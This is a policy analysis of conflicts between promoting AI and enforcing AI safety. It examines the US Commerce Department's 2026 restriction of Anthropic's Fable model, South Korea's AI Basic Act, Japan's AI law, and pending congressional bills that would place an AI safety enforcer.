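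Export controls are also a poor tool for safety. They exist to keep technology from foreigners, and they kept Fable from Americans only because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A developer that verified its users' nationality could have kept selling the model to Americans. If the danger was that an American might use a model to make a pathogen, the secretary would have had to justify the controls by describing it as a danger of exporting the model.

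The process also had few of the protections that companies normally get from a regulator. Anthropic got 90 minutes' notice and a private letter, whereas Japan's nuclear regulator applied a published standard after a long technical review when it refused to let the Tsuruga reactor restart. Critics quoted by Roytburg and Nolan warn that an informal system with no published criteria and no appeal lets the government favour some companies over others. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was on "very shaky legal ground".

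On the public evidence, the Commerce Department may have refused a product in June for a weak reason, without showing that its own testers agreed. That is a stronger complaint about its conduct in June than the usual fear about a promotional department, which is that it will approve too much.

The system is still voluntary, but since this episode a company that declines to lend its model to the government has had to consider what Lutnick might do. In July a congressman asked Kessler how the government could make the next developer cooperate. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit their models if they did not follow the route in Trump's order. Lutnick had also reserved the right to change the controls on Anthropic's models "should circumstances change", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

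### The department's case for keeping the work

The department can argue that it already has the staff to test AI. According to Transformer, CAISI is widely thought to have some of the best technical talent in Washington, including Paul Christiano, who previously led model alignment work at OpenAI. Altman called the government's technical abilities "impressive" after the GPT-5.6 tests, though he had an obvious incentive to praise them.

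The department can also point to AI companies' trust in it. Five leading developers have signed agreements with CAISI, and they often give it versions of their models with the safeguards removed. They might hesitate to give those versions to an agency whose only job was to find fault. NIST also has a long record of working with companies on technical standards.

There is also an economic argument. The Federation of American Scientists sees the department's jobs as depending on the same knowledge. Officials who understand how a model fails can write better standards, choose more sensibly which exports to restrict, and reassure foreign buyers. In the multitask model, testing and promotion would then be complements.

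The experts could move to another department, which weakens the argument about skill. Any department would struggle to hire enough of them. The Federation of American Scientists notes that new PhDs at AI companies often earn twice the federal pay cap, and senior researchers at least five times as much. It proposes that the Commerce Department sponsor a separate research laboratory that could pay more. This would help with recruitment but leave the laboratory tied to a department that promotes AI.

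The argument about trust has been weaker since June, because a developer that shows CAISI a flaw now gives information to a department that has shut down a rival's product. So far the companies have responded by cooperating more, and Anthropic offered its own staff to work alongside the government's testers. They may be cooperating out of trust or out of fear. One person told Axios that the lesson of June was that "Companies will not screw with the White House."

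### What separation would have changed

If CAISI had belonged to the Energy Department in June 2026, Jassy would still have called the White House, the NSA would still have wanted controls, and Lutnick would still have had the legal power to impose them. The main difference is that another cabinet secretary would have been responsible for CAISI's opinion of Fable's safeguards and could have objected in writing. But Lutnick could have ignored the objection, because he did not need the Energy Department's agreement to send his letter.

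Separation might have made more difference to smaller matters. The Commerce Department removed the testing agreements from its website, and a CAISI outside the department would have controlled its own pages. The effect on the change of director in April depends on whose account is right. Moving CAISI would have taken the decision about Burns away from the department, if it was the department that changed its mind. It would have made no difference if the White House removed Burns, because the president's staff can put the same pressure on any department.

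The White House also made the request to OpenAI. The plan to put CAISI's senior officials under White House direction would reduce the Commerce Department's influence without a new law, but the White House promotes AI too. Some members of Congress want to establish CAISI in statute or move it out of the department. Moving it would address the conflict inside the department, but not pressure from the White House.

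Requiring the commerce secretary to publish CAISI's findings might have done more than moving CAISI out of the department. Anthropic, which lost the most from the June decision, still thinks the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a law that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts". Such a law could require the secretary to publish the findings, with secrets removed, and to explain any decision that went against them. Lutnick could still have blocked Fable, but he would have had to explain why he did not accept his own testers' view of its safeguards.

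## South Korea: one ministry to promote AI and enforce its safety law

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, makes the Ministry of Science and ICT responsible for both promoting the AI industry and enforcing binding safety duties on it. The ministry can order a company to suspend a product, which neither CAISI nor Britain's AI Security Institute can do. But the largest fine it can impose is about $20,000, it has suspended fines for at least a year, and the rules it wrote apply the strictest duties to few products.

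### What the Act contains

The purpose clause of the *Framework Act on the Development of Artificial Intelligence and Establishment of Trust* (CSET translation, 2025) combines protecting human rights and dignity with "strengthening national competitiveness". The Act has 17 articles on developing AI and its industry, covering training data, start-ups, overseas expansion, industrial clusters and data centres, according to the official English contents list from KLRI (2026), a Korean legal research institute. The chapter on ethics and trust has ten articles, six of which set tasks for companies.

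| What the duty covers | What the company must do |
|---|---|
| Products using high-impact or generative AI | Tell users in advance, and label what generative AI produces |
| High-impact AI | Manage risks, explain results where feasible, protect users, provide human oversight and keep records |
| The largest models | Identify, assess and reduce risks, monitor accidents and report the results to the minister |
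| Large foreign companies | Appoint a representative in South Korea |

High-impact AI means a system that could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights and is used in a listed area, such as drinking water, medical devices, hiring or loans. Each company has to judge whether its product qualifies, and can ask the ministry to confirm.

*Emulating Brussels but Recalibrating in Seoul*, by Sangchul Park (2026), is the fullest account of the law. Park, a law professor at Seoul National University, advised the ministry in 2021 not to copy the European Union's approach and now sits on the presidential council on AI, so his account is partly an insider's criticism.

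### What the numbers mean for the power to refuse

The Act does not require developers to get a licence before they release a model. The ministry can act only after release, and three numbers affect how much it can do.

The first is the threshold for the largest models, 10²⁶ computing operations in training. To be covered, a model must also use state-of-the-art technology and pose broad, significant risks to life, safety or basic rights. According to Park, no Korean model had reached the threshold by early 2026, and probably only a few American ones had, such as Grok 4, at an estimated 5 × 10²⁶. The duty therefore falls on foreign developers, whom the ministry has less reason to protect. But Park reports that the government considered American companies' views carefully to avoid a trade dispute with the United States. The threshold also leaves out the computing power a model uses to answer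 questions, though using more of it can make the model more capable. A model trained with 0.9 × 10²⁶ operations would be exempt even if tests showed it to be dangerous.

The second number is the maximum fine, 30 million won. A foreign company must appoint a representative if its annual revenue is at least 1 trillion won or if it meets another of the possible grounds. For a company with revenue of exactly 1 trillion won, the maximum fine is 0.003% of revenue. Other Korean regulators can seek much larger fines. *공정위, 애플 '시리' AI기능 지연…부당광고 혐의 심의 착수* (박, 2026) reports that in November 2026, examiners at the Fair Trade Commission recommended fining Apple for advertising AI features when it was unsure when they would be ready. The examiners put the related sales at 3.35 trillion won. The commission has yet to decide, but a fine of 0.1% of those sales would be more than 100 times the AI Basic Act's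 maximum.

A suspension order could cost a company far more than a fine. According to DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in South Korea*, the minister can inspect companies and order them to correct or suspend what they are doing. Such an order follows a breach of the Act, so the ministry would probably have to show that the developer of a dangerous model had failed to manage its risks, not just that the model was dangerous.

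The Ministry of Science and ICT (2025) announced a grace period of at least a year, during which it would not fine companies and would help them comply. Park adds that the ministry will investigate only serious cases during that period, such as deaths or human rights abuses. The ministry is therefore likely to learn of many dangers only after someone has been hurt.

Some lawmakers proposed delaying enforcement for three years, but their bill failed to win support in committee. The ministry then introduced its own, shorter grace period by choosing not to use most of its powers. A regulator that did not also promote the industry might have done the same, because the government issued the detailed rules only the day before the Act took effect. But the grace period lasts "at least" a year, so the ministry that promotes the industry also decides when fines will begin.

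### Whom the rules protect

The Act left many details to the ministry, which used its guidelines to reduce the number of companies with duties. Suppose a developer makes software that ranks job applicants, a start-up resells it, and an employer uses it to reject someone.

| | EU AI Act | Korean ministry's guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Must protect applicants | Must protect the employer |
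| Reseller | Has lighter duties | Must protect the employer |
| Employer | Must protect applicants | Counts as a user whom others must protect |
| Applicant | Protected | Mostly unprotected |

The Act protects "users", which the ministry interprets to include businesses that use AI on other people. Applicants benefit directly only from an assessment of the product's effect on basic rights. Companies must try to carry out this assessment but face no penalty for skipping it. The guidelines also recommend considering affected people. Courts could reject the ministry's interpretation of "users".

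The guidelines also narrow the definition of high-impact AI. Hiring software, for example, qualifies only if it is fully automated, so the strictest duties don't apply to developers and resellers of software that leaves the final decision to a person. The ministry has acknowledged that few products other than highly automated cars currently qualify, and describes the rules as preparation for future risks.

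A ministry that wanted its industry to grow would have had good reason to write rules like these, but Park explains them differently. The officials in charge of AI came from the telecoms side of the ministry, which was used to protecting phone companies' customers, including businesses. Park thinks they chose one law for every industry to win authority over AI before other ministries did, then narrowed it when companies complained and other governments moved towards lighter rules. If Park is right, a dual mandate can produce too many rules as well as too few, because officials may value the power to regulate as much as the industry's growth.

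### Who can check the ministry

The Presidential Council on National AI Strategy has the most influence over the ministry. In its February 2026 action plan, the council told the ministry to amend the Act, partly to protect "affected persons" instead of users. That would strengthen the law for job applicants and patients. But the council also warned in the plan that overlapping AI bills from separate ministries could undermine the country's competitiveness in AI, so it has promotional aims of its own. In November it decided that ministries should amend existing laws before proposing new ones on AI, according to 김 (2026), in *AI 입법, 기존 법률 개정 우선…국가AI전략위 3차 전체회의서 확정*. The council also plans a separate law for defence and security, which the Act does not cover.

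The AI Safety Institute, which opened in November 2024 before the Act passed, can advise the ministry but not overrule it. Stimson Center's *South Korea’s AI Basic Act* explains that the Act makes the science minister responsible for setting up or running such an institute to study AI risks. The ministry also assigned the institute to draft the safety guideline for the largest models.

The data protection commission will be able to refuse some AI projects, though only over their use of personal data. Some services need original recordings of people's voices or faces, which companies could use only in trials under a regulatory sandbox. In May 2026 the science ministry exempted a trauma-care project that films resuscitation rooms, where many patients are unconscious, from obtaining consent beforehand. The project had to obtain consent afterwards and hide patients' identities. *AI, 안전 검증하면서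 혁신으로 나아가야* (권, 2026) describes an amendment passed in August that will let companies develop AI with such data outside the sandbox if the commission approves. The amendment, which had not taken effect by September, relaxes privacy law but gives the decision to a body that does not promote AI.

The ministry wanted the law to include a principle of allowing AI first and regulating it later. In 2023 the National Human Rights Commission, which has only advisory power, recommended deleting the principle, and the National Assembly eventually followed this recommendation.

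The Assembly's science committee oversees the ministry but has little expertise. Parties choose members who will fight over broadcasting, so 11 of the 20 members are former journalists and only three have a background in science or technology, by Park's count. The American Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, by contrast, understood its technology well but wanted more reactors. Both committees worked closely with the body they were supposed to check.

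### The first ten months

The ministry does not appear to have announced any investigation, order or fine under the Act by late November 2026. This is expected during the grace period, so it is weak evidence of how strict the ministry will be later. Most of its visible work has been answering questions. By September its help desk had received 461 online enquiries, 212 of which concerned telling users about AI and labelling its output (조, 2026, *AI기본법 곳곳 '해석 공백'…워터마크·고영향AI 혼선 여전*).

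The first amendments to take effect did more to promote AI than to make it safe. From 21 July, public bodies had to consider AI products first when buying goods and services, according to 이데일리's *AI기본법 시행 반년…‘세계 두 번째’ 타이틀 뒤 남은 과제는* (2026). The amendments also included help for people who have difficulty using AI.

Lawmakers proposed nine more bills between 22 June and 3 August, and these were more mixed. 안 (2026), in *고위험 AI 관리부터 생성물 표시 완화까지…올 1월 시행 'AI기본법' 개정안 10여건*, describes one that would let the state designate and control models that threaten national security. Another would make companies limit in advance what their AI agents may do. A third would end the labelling duty for simple edits such as colour correction. In September a group reviewing the Act for the government moved on to drafting amendments.

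Companies and their critics disagree about what the Act covers. In October the country's main big-business federation asked for 19 changes and complained that AI used only inside a company faced the same rules as AI sold to customers (박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*). In November, by contrast, a lawyer, Kang Ji-won, said that a bank that screens loan applicants with its own software could argue that it provides loans, not AI, and so has no duties under the Act. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them, and would find it harder to challenge the result. 김 (2026), in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*, also quotes a parliamentary researcher, Jeong Jun-hwa, who thinks the Act does too little to compensate victims of AI accidents but wants lawmakers to study the costs of new rules before adding them.

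The day after the Act took effect, four civil society organisations accused it of ignoring citizens' safety and human rights. They wanted it to ban some uses of AI, as the EU does, but it bans none. American industry groups think the Act goes too far. *One Law Sets South Korea's AI Policy* (2025), by ITIF, a Washington think tank that favours innovation, praises the Act's ambition but warns that its "blunt regulatory mandates" could undermine that ambition.

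The ministry has continued to promote the industry. In November it drafted rules that would exempt AI data centres of up to 50 megawatts outside the Seoul region from an assessment of their effect on the electricity grid, according to *비수도권 50MW 이하 AIDC 전력평가 면제...지원 기준 구체화* (박, 2026).

### The government's reasons

The reasons for combining the two jobs were partly political. An earlier bill died in 2024 after opposition from civil society groups and the human rights commission. Putting support for industry and safety duties in one law gave each side a reason to support it. Ministry officials privately suggested that they mainly wanted a legal basis for promotion and had to accept regulation to get the law passed. This helps explain why the law exists, but not why the same ministry has to carry out both parts, since the Assembly could have given the safety duties to a different body.

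When the Act took effect, the ministry said the law focused on promoting industry and followed a principle of "minimum necessary regulation". The ministry also wants South Korea to become one of the world's three leading AI powers. Its argument for a gentle start is strongest for small companies, which had almost no time to study the final rules. The Asia Business Daily's *Government to Ease 'Fact-Finding Investigation' Clause in AI Basic Act* reports that some fear a single investigation could cripple a start-up, and that the government promised exceptions. The argument is weaker for the developers of the largest models, which can afford lawyers and safety staff.

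Like South Korea's ministry, the European Commission's AI Office both supports AI development and oversees general-purpose models. 이 and 남 (2026) report in *EU AI법 집행 본격화…"국내 영향 제한, 대응은 필수* that the EU's powers to penalise developers of these models took effect in August 2026.

### Japan's 2025 AI law

Japan's AI law avoids a dual mandate by imposing very little regulation. The 2025 law promotes the research, development and use of AI, relies on official guidance, voluntary cooperation and international norms, and sets no fines. Japan moved its nuclear regulator out of the trade ministry after Fukushima, but the AI law creates no comparable enforcement work to separate from promotion. South Korea's ministry can order a developer that has neglected a serious risk to suspend its product, even if the ministry is reluctant to do so, while a Japanese official using the AI law would have to persuade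 the developer to act.

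## Where bills in Congress would place an AI safety enforcer

Most AI safety proposals in Congress would follow South Korea in giving enforcement to a department that promotes the industry, in this case the Commerce Department. The main exception would give enforcement to the Energy Department, which runs AI projects with the leading developers. None of the proposals below would create a separate commission like the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Several would instead limit the commerce secretary's freedom to overlook a danger.

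| Proposal | Who would hold the power | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Security and Innovation Act | Nobody, because CAISI would stay in NIST and only test | A House committee approved it in June |
| Great American AI Act | CAISI, outside NIST but still in Commerce | Draft, never introduced |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The commerce secretary and a new under secretary | In House committees |
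| FRONTIER Act, November revision | A Commerce Office of AI Security under an assistant secretary | Revised text, not passed |
| SAFE AI Act | A new regulator in Commerce | Discussion draft |
| MONITOR Act | A new regulator in Commerce that would license models | New Senate bill |
| Senator Cantwell's framework | NIST would set standards, with the enforcer undecided | Principles only |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | The Energy Department | Senate bill from 2025, not passed |

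### Writing CAISI into law

The AI Security and Innovation Act, as set out in the House Science Committee's *Amendment in the Nature of a Substitute to H.R. 9363* (2026), would establish CAISI in law, so that a commerce secretary could not abolish it alone. The bill would rename CAISI the Center for AI Security and Innovation and keep it in NIST. The commerce secretary would choose its director. The centre would measure AI's risks and support America's "continued leadership" in AI research and development. It would have no regulatory or enforcement powers.

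The lawmakers who have discussed moving CAISI to the Energy Department also considered the State and Defense Departments, according to Transformer. But the bill says only that the secretary "may" study moving it elsewhere within the Commerce Department.

The bill also lets the director decide whether to publish CAISI's assessments. Information that a company gave CAISI could not be made public without the company's consent, and no federal, state or local government could use it to regulate the company's related activities. This would encourage companies to cooperate, but if a company told CAISI about a dangerous flaw, another agency might be unable to act on it. It is unclear whether the ban would cover CAISI's own test results.

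One provision would let the director send assessments directly to the National Security Council and the White House science office, without going through the commerce secretary. Officials there would then know about a danger even if the secretary preferred to ignore it, but the public might still not know.

### A regulator inside Commerce

In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the draft Great American AI Act, which would have moved CAISI out of NIST. LawAI, a legal research institute, explains that the draft would also have put CAISI in charge of a system of private auditors, called independent verification organisations, that would check how well developers were controlling their risks. Transformer notes that developers would have had to hire a licensed auditor but would not have had to follow its recommendations.

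The two representatives introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, in July. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, who would write the rules, receive accident reports and license the auditors. The commerce secretary could suspend use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk, including use inside the company that made it.

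That is a real power to refuse, but the standard for routine assessments would let promotion back into safety decisions. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would have auditors assess whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model is expected to bring $20 billion in benefits and has a 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. Its expected harm is $10 billion, so it could pass. Weighing benefits is reasonable in principle, but both figures would be guesses, and the under secretary who approved the auditors' methods would work for a department that runs an export programme for American AI.

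The July bill would also have made the commerce secretary's emergency orders the only way for a federal official to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. States could not have imposed new auditing, transparency or incident-reporting duties on developers for such risks, so few other officials could have stepped in if the secretary did nothing.

Trahan's revisions of 19 November would create an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, led by a Senate-confirmed assistant secretary. Two rival proposals, the SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act, would also place the enforcer in Commerce. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act the same day (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026), and a discussion draft followed. Senator Adam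 Schiff's MONITOR Act would go furthest, requiring government approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026) report that all three proposals would let the government block dangerous models.

Senator Maria Cantwell, the leading Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, released a less detailed framework in October. NIST would set safety standards, and government and private testers would continuously check models against them. Roll Call's *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026) quotes a committee aide as saying that enforcement would be settled in later discussions. An official outside the Commerce Department could therefore still enforce the standards. The aide also suggested that testing whether models could help with biological or nuclear weapons might require national security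 experts, whom NIST would have to borrow from elsewhere.

### The Energy Department

Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. It would have the Energy Department run a testing programme, which developers of the most advanced AI systems would have to join before releasing them. A company that released a system without taking part would face fines of at least $1 million a day. The bill clearly requires testing, but it is less clear about whether the department could refuse a model that did badly.

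The department is well equipped to test AI models. Its national laboratories design and maintain nuclear weapons, so they have scientists with security clearances, secure buildings and some of the world's fastest computers. They could test whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon without showing secret details to a private auditor.

The Department of Energy's history is less reassuring, because it inherited the Atomic Energy Commission's promotional work and still promotes nuclear power. It also now works closely with AI companies. In December 2025 it announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for the Genesis Mission, a programme to use AI to speed up scientific research. It has also offered federal land for AI data centres.

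The Energy Department would face a different conflict from the one at Commerce. It is mainly a partner and customer of AI companies, and isn't responsible for selling their products abroad. But its laboratories might be relying on a company for a major research project when its testers found that the company's new model could help someone make a nerve agent. The energy secretary would then have to choose between enforcing the law and keeping the project on schedule. A customer has some reason to want a safe product, but the laboratories could use the model securely while it remained dangerous in public hands.

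Some legislation would give the department more of both kinds of work. According to Cybersecurity Dive, a House AI bill would have NIST and the Energy Department set up centres with private companies to test models' security. LawAI notes that the draft Great American AI Act would also have had the two bodies lead alliances with friendly governments on AI research and standards.

Moving enforcement to the Energy Department would therefore replace one conflict of interest with another. The move would make more sense if the main worry were weapons, where the department's expertise matters most. Alternatively, its laboratories could do the secret tests while a different body decides whether to stop the model.

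### Substitutes for a separate regulator

If Congress leaves enforcement with a promotional department, it can still make dangers harder for that department to miss or hide.

The July FRONTIER Act would have made the largest developers hire a licensed auditor. The audits would help the government find out about dangers, but each developer would choose and pay its own auditor, much as Boeing paid the employees who certified its aircraft. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) counts roughly five frontier developers. If an auditor earned equal fees from all five, one harsh report could cost it a fifth of its income.

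The bill tried to counter this pressure. An auditor could lose its licence if models it had approved turned out not to be safe enough, unless it had warned the developer and recommended an adequate fix. The GAO would also report each year on whether the evaluators were independent of the industry. A simpler remedy is for the government to assign the evaluators, so that a developer could not replace a strict one. But if the Commerce Department assigned them, it could choose lenient ones.

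The July bill would have let auditors see a developer's unredacted records at any time. An auditor who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have had 72 hours to report it to the commerce secretary. These provisions address the first test, finding out about a danger. They would have applied only to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years. A smaller company could have made an equally dangerous model without such an auditor.

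In *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation objected that the bill gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. An employee may know what a company left out of the records its auditor sees.

Access is also of little use without enough testers. The Institute for Security and Technology makes this point about a proposal that would require CAISI to evaluate models before release but let developers release them anyway if CAISI missed a deadline. If companies released 20 models a year and CAISI could finish only 10 evaluations, half the models would reach the public without a completed evaluation. A department that promotes AI could weaken such a law by hiring too few testers.

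**Senate confirmation.** *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that the July bill created its powerful under secretary in a single line of definitions. The commerce secretary alone would have appointed this official, although the department's other under secretaries need Senate approval. The November revision requires Senate confirmation but makes the official an assistant secretary, who normally ranks below an under secretary.

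At a confirmation hearing, senators could ask a nominee to promise to publish findings, or question the nominee's ties to AI companies. This could make the official more likely to publish them and somewhat more willing to refuse a model. The effect would fade after the hearing, because the president could dismiss the official at any time and appoint a temporary replacement.

Under the July bill, the secretary would have to state the basis for every emergency order and the conditions for lifting it. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90 days, unless the secretary made a new finding of danger. The developer could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could then appeal to a federal court in Washington. Congress would receive every order.

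These rules would give the government a clear legal power to say no and require it to explain its reasons. They would also have given Anthropic much better protection than it had in June 2026. But they guard mainly against unjustified refusals. A developer could challenge an order, but the summary describes no way for the public to challenge a secretary who failed to act on a serious warning. Requiring a judge to issue the order would not solve this, because the secretary would still have to decide whether to ask for one.

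**State laws.** California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier developers' transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. These laws help uncover and publicize dangers. Their enforcers don't answer to the commerce secretary, so enforcement can continue when the federal government loses interest. But the laws mostly require companies to disclose and plan, which makes them a weaker substitute for the power to refuse. States also have reasons to promote AI, especially California, where many developers are based.

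The draft Great American AI Act would have overridden state laws on AI development for three years. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) quotes Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation, objecting that the draft would turn today's minimum state protections into a "federal ceiling". The July FRONTIER Act narrowed the ban on state laws to those creating new duties on catastrophic risk. It let state attorneys general sign up to receive reports and enforce some of the federal rules, with fines of up to $1 million per violation per day. In December, Hashim and colleagues found that none of the three leading bills would override stronger state laws.

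If state laws stay in force, developers could face different reporting rules in different states. Senator Ted Cruz, the Republican chair of the Senate Commerce Committee, wants a federal standard to address this "patchwork". This objection to state laws would be more persuasive if the federal enforcer did not also promote the industry. A second enforcer is worth some duplicated paperwork when the only other one is also a promoter.

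### The case for using an existing department

Putting the enforcer in the Commerce Department would save time. The July FRONTIER Act gave the under secretary 180 days to write three sets of rules, which would be hard for an agency that first had to find offices, lawyers and staff. Commerce already has CAISI, with its testers and its agreements with developers.

But the July bill did not mention CAISI and relied on a new office, with no authorised budget or special hiring powers. The LessWrong post argues that this would be slower than using CAISI, even though CAISI had recently lost its head, Chris Fall, and its head of safety, Paul Christiano. Putting an enforcer in an existing department therefore doesn't guarantee that it will inherit the department's experts. A separate agency need not be slow to start. The NRC opened about three months after its founding law because it inherited the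 AEC's staff. An AI commission could take CAISI's staff, though CAISI has far fewer people than the AEC had.

A new agency would also cost more, since it could not share the department's lawyers and administrators. Even CAISI's supporters have struggled to get it more money. According to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026), Obernolte called the $20 million a year in the AI Security and Innovation Act "insufficient" and proposed an amendment to raise it to $100 million, but withdrew it. Transformer explains that a House rule had capped the amount. The bill would also let the centre hire no more than 15 experts under special pay rules.

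Some safety groups seem to care more about an enforcer's powers than its location. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026), Consumer Reports and other organisations asked for binding government standards, compulsory independent audits and the preservation of state laws. They did not ask Congress to keep enforcement out of the Commerce Department. That priority is sensible, because a separate body that lacked powers, as CAISI does, could not enforce standards. But Congress would find it easier to place a new enforcer outside Commerce at the start than to move it later, once companies and officials had got used to its location.

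### Before the new Congress

None of these proposals had become law by early December 2026. The House Science Committee approved the AI Security and Innovation Act unanimously in June. The FRONTIER Act went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science Committee on 23 July (LegiScan, *US HB9925*, 2026). One of its sponsors, Suhas Subramanyam, hoped for a committee vote in September (Kelley, *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan, Obernolte, Beyer and seven other members were still urging House leaders to act in mid-September (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026).

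Bills that have not passed will expire when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Lawmakers may increase their oversight of AI policy even before they pass a law. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients after the Democrats' gains in November, expects more congressional oversight and advises AI companies to prepare for inquiries early in the new Congress. Such inquiries could make unpublished CAISI findings public.
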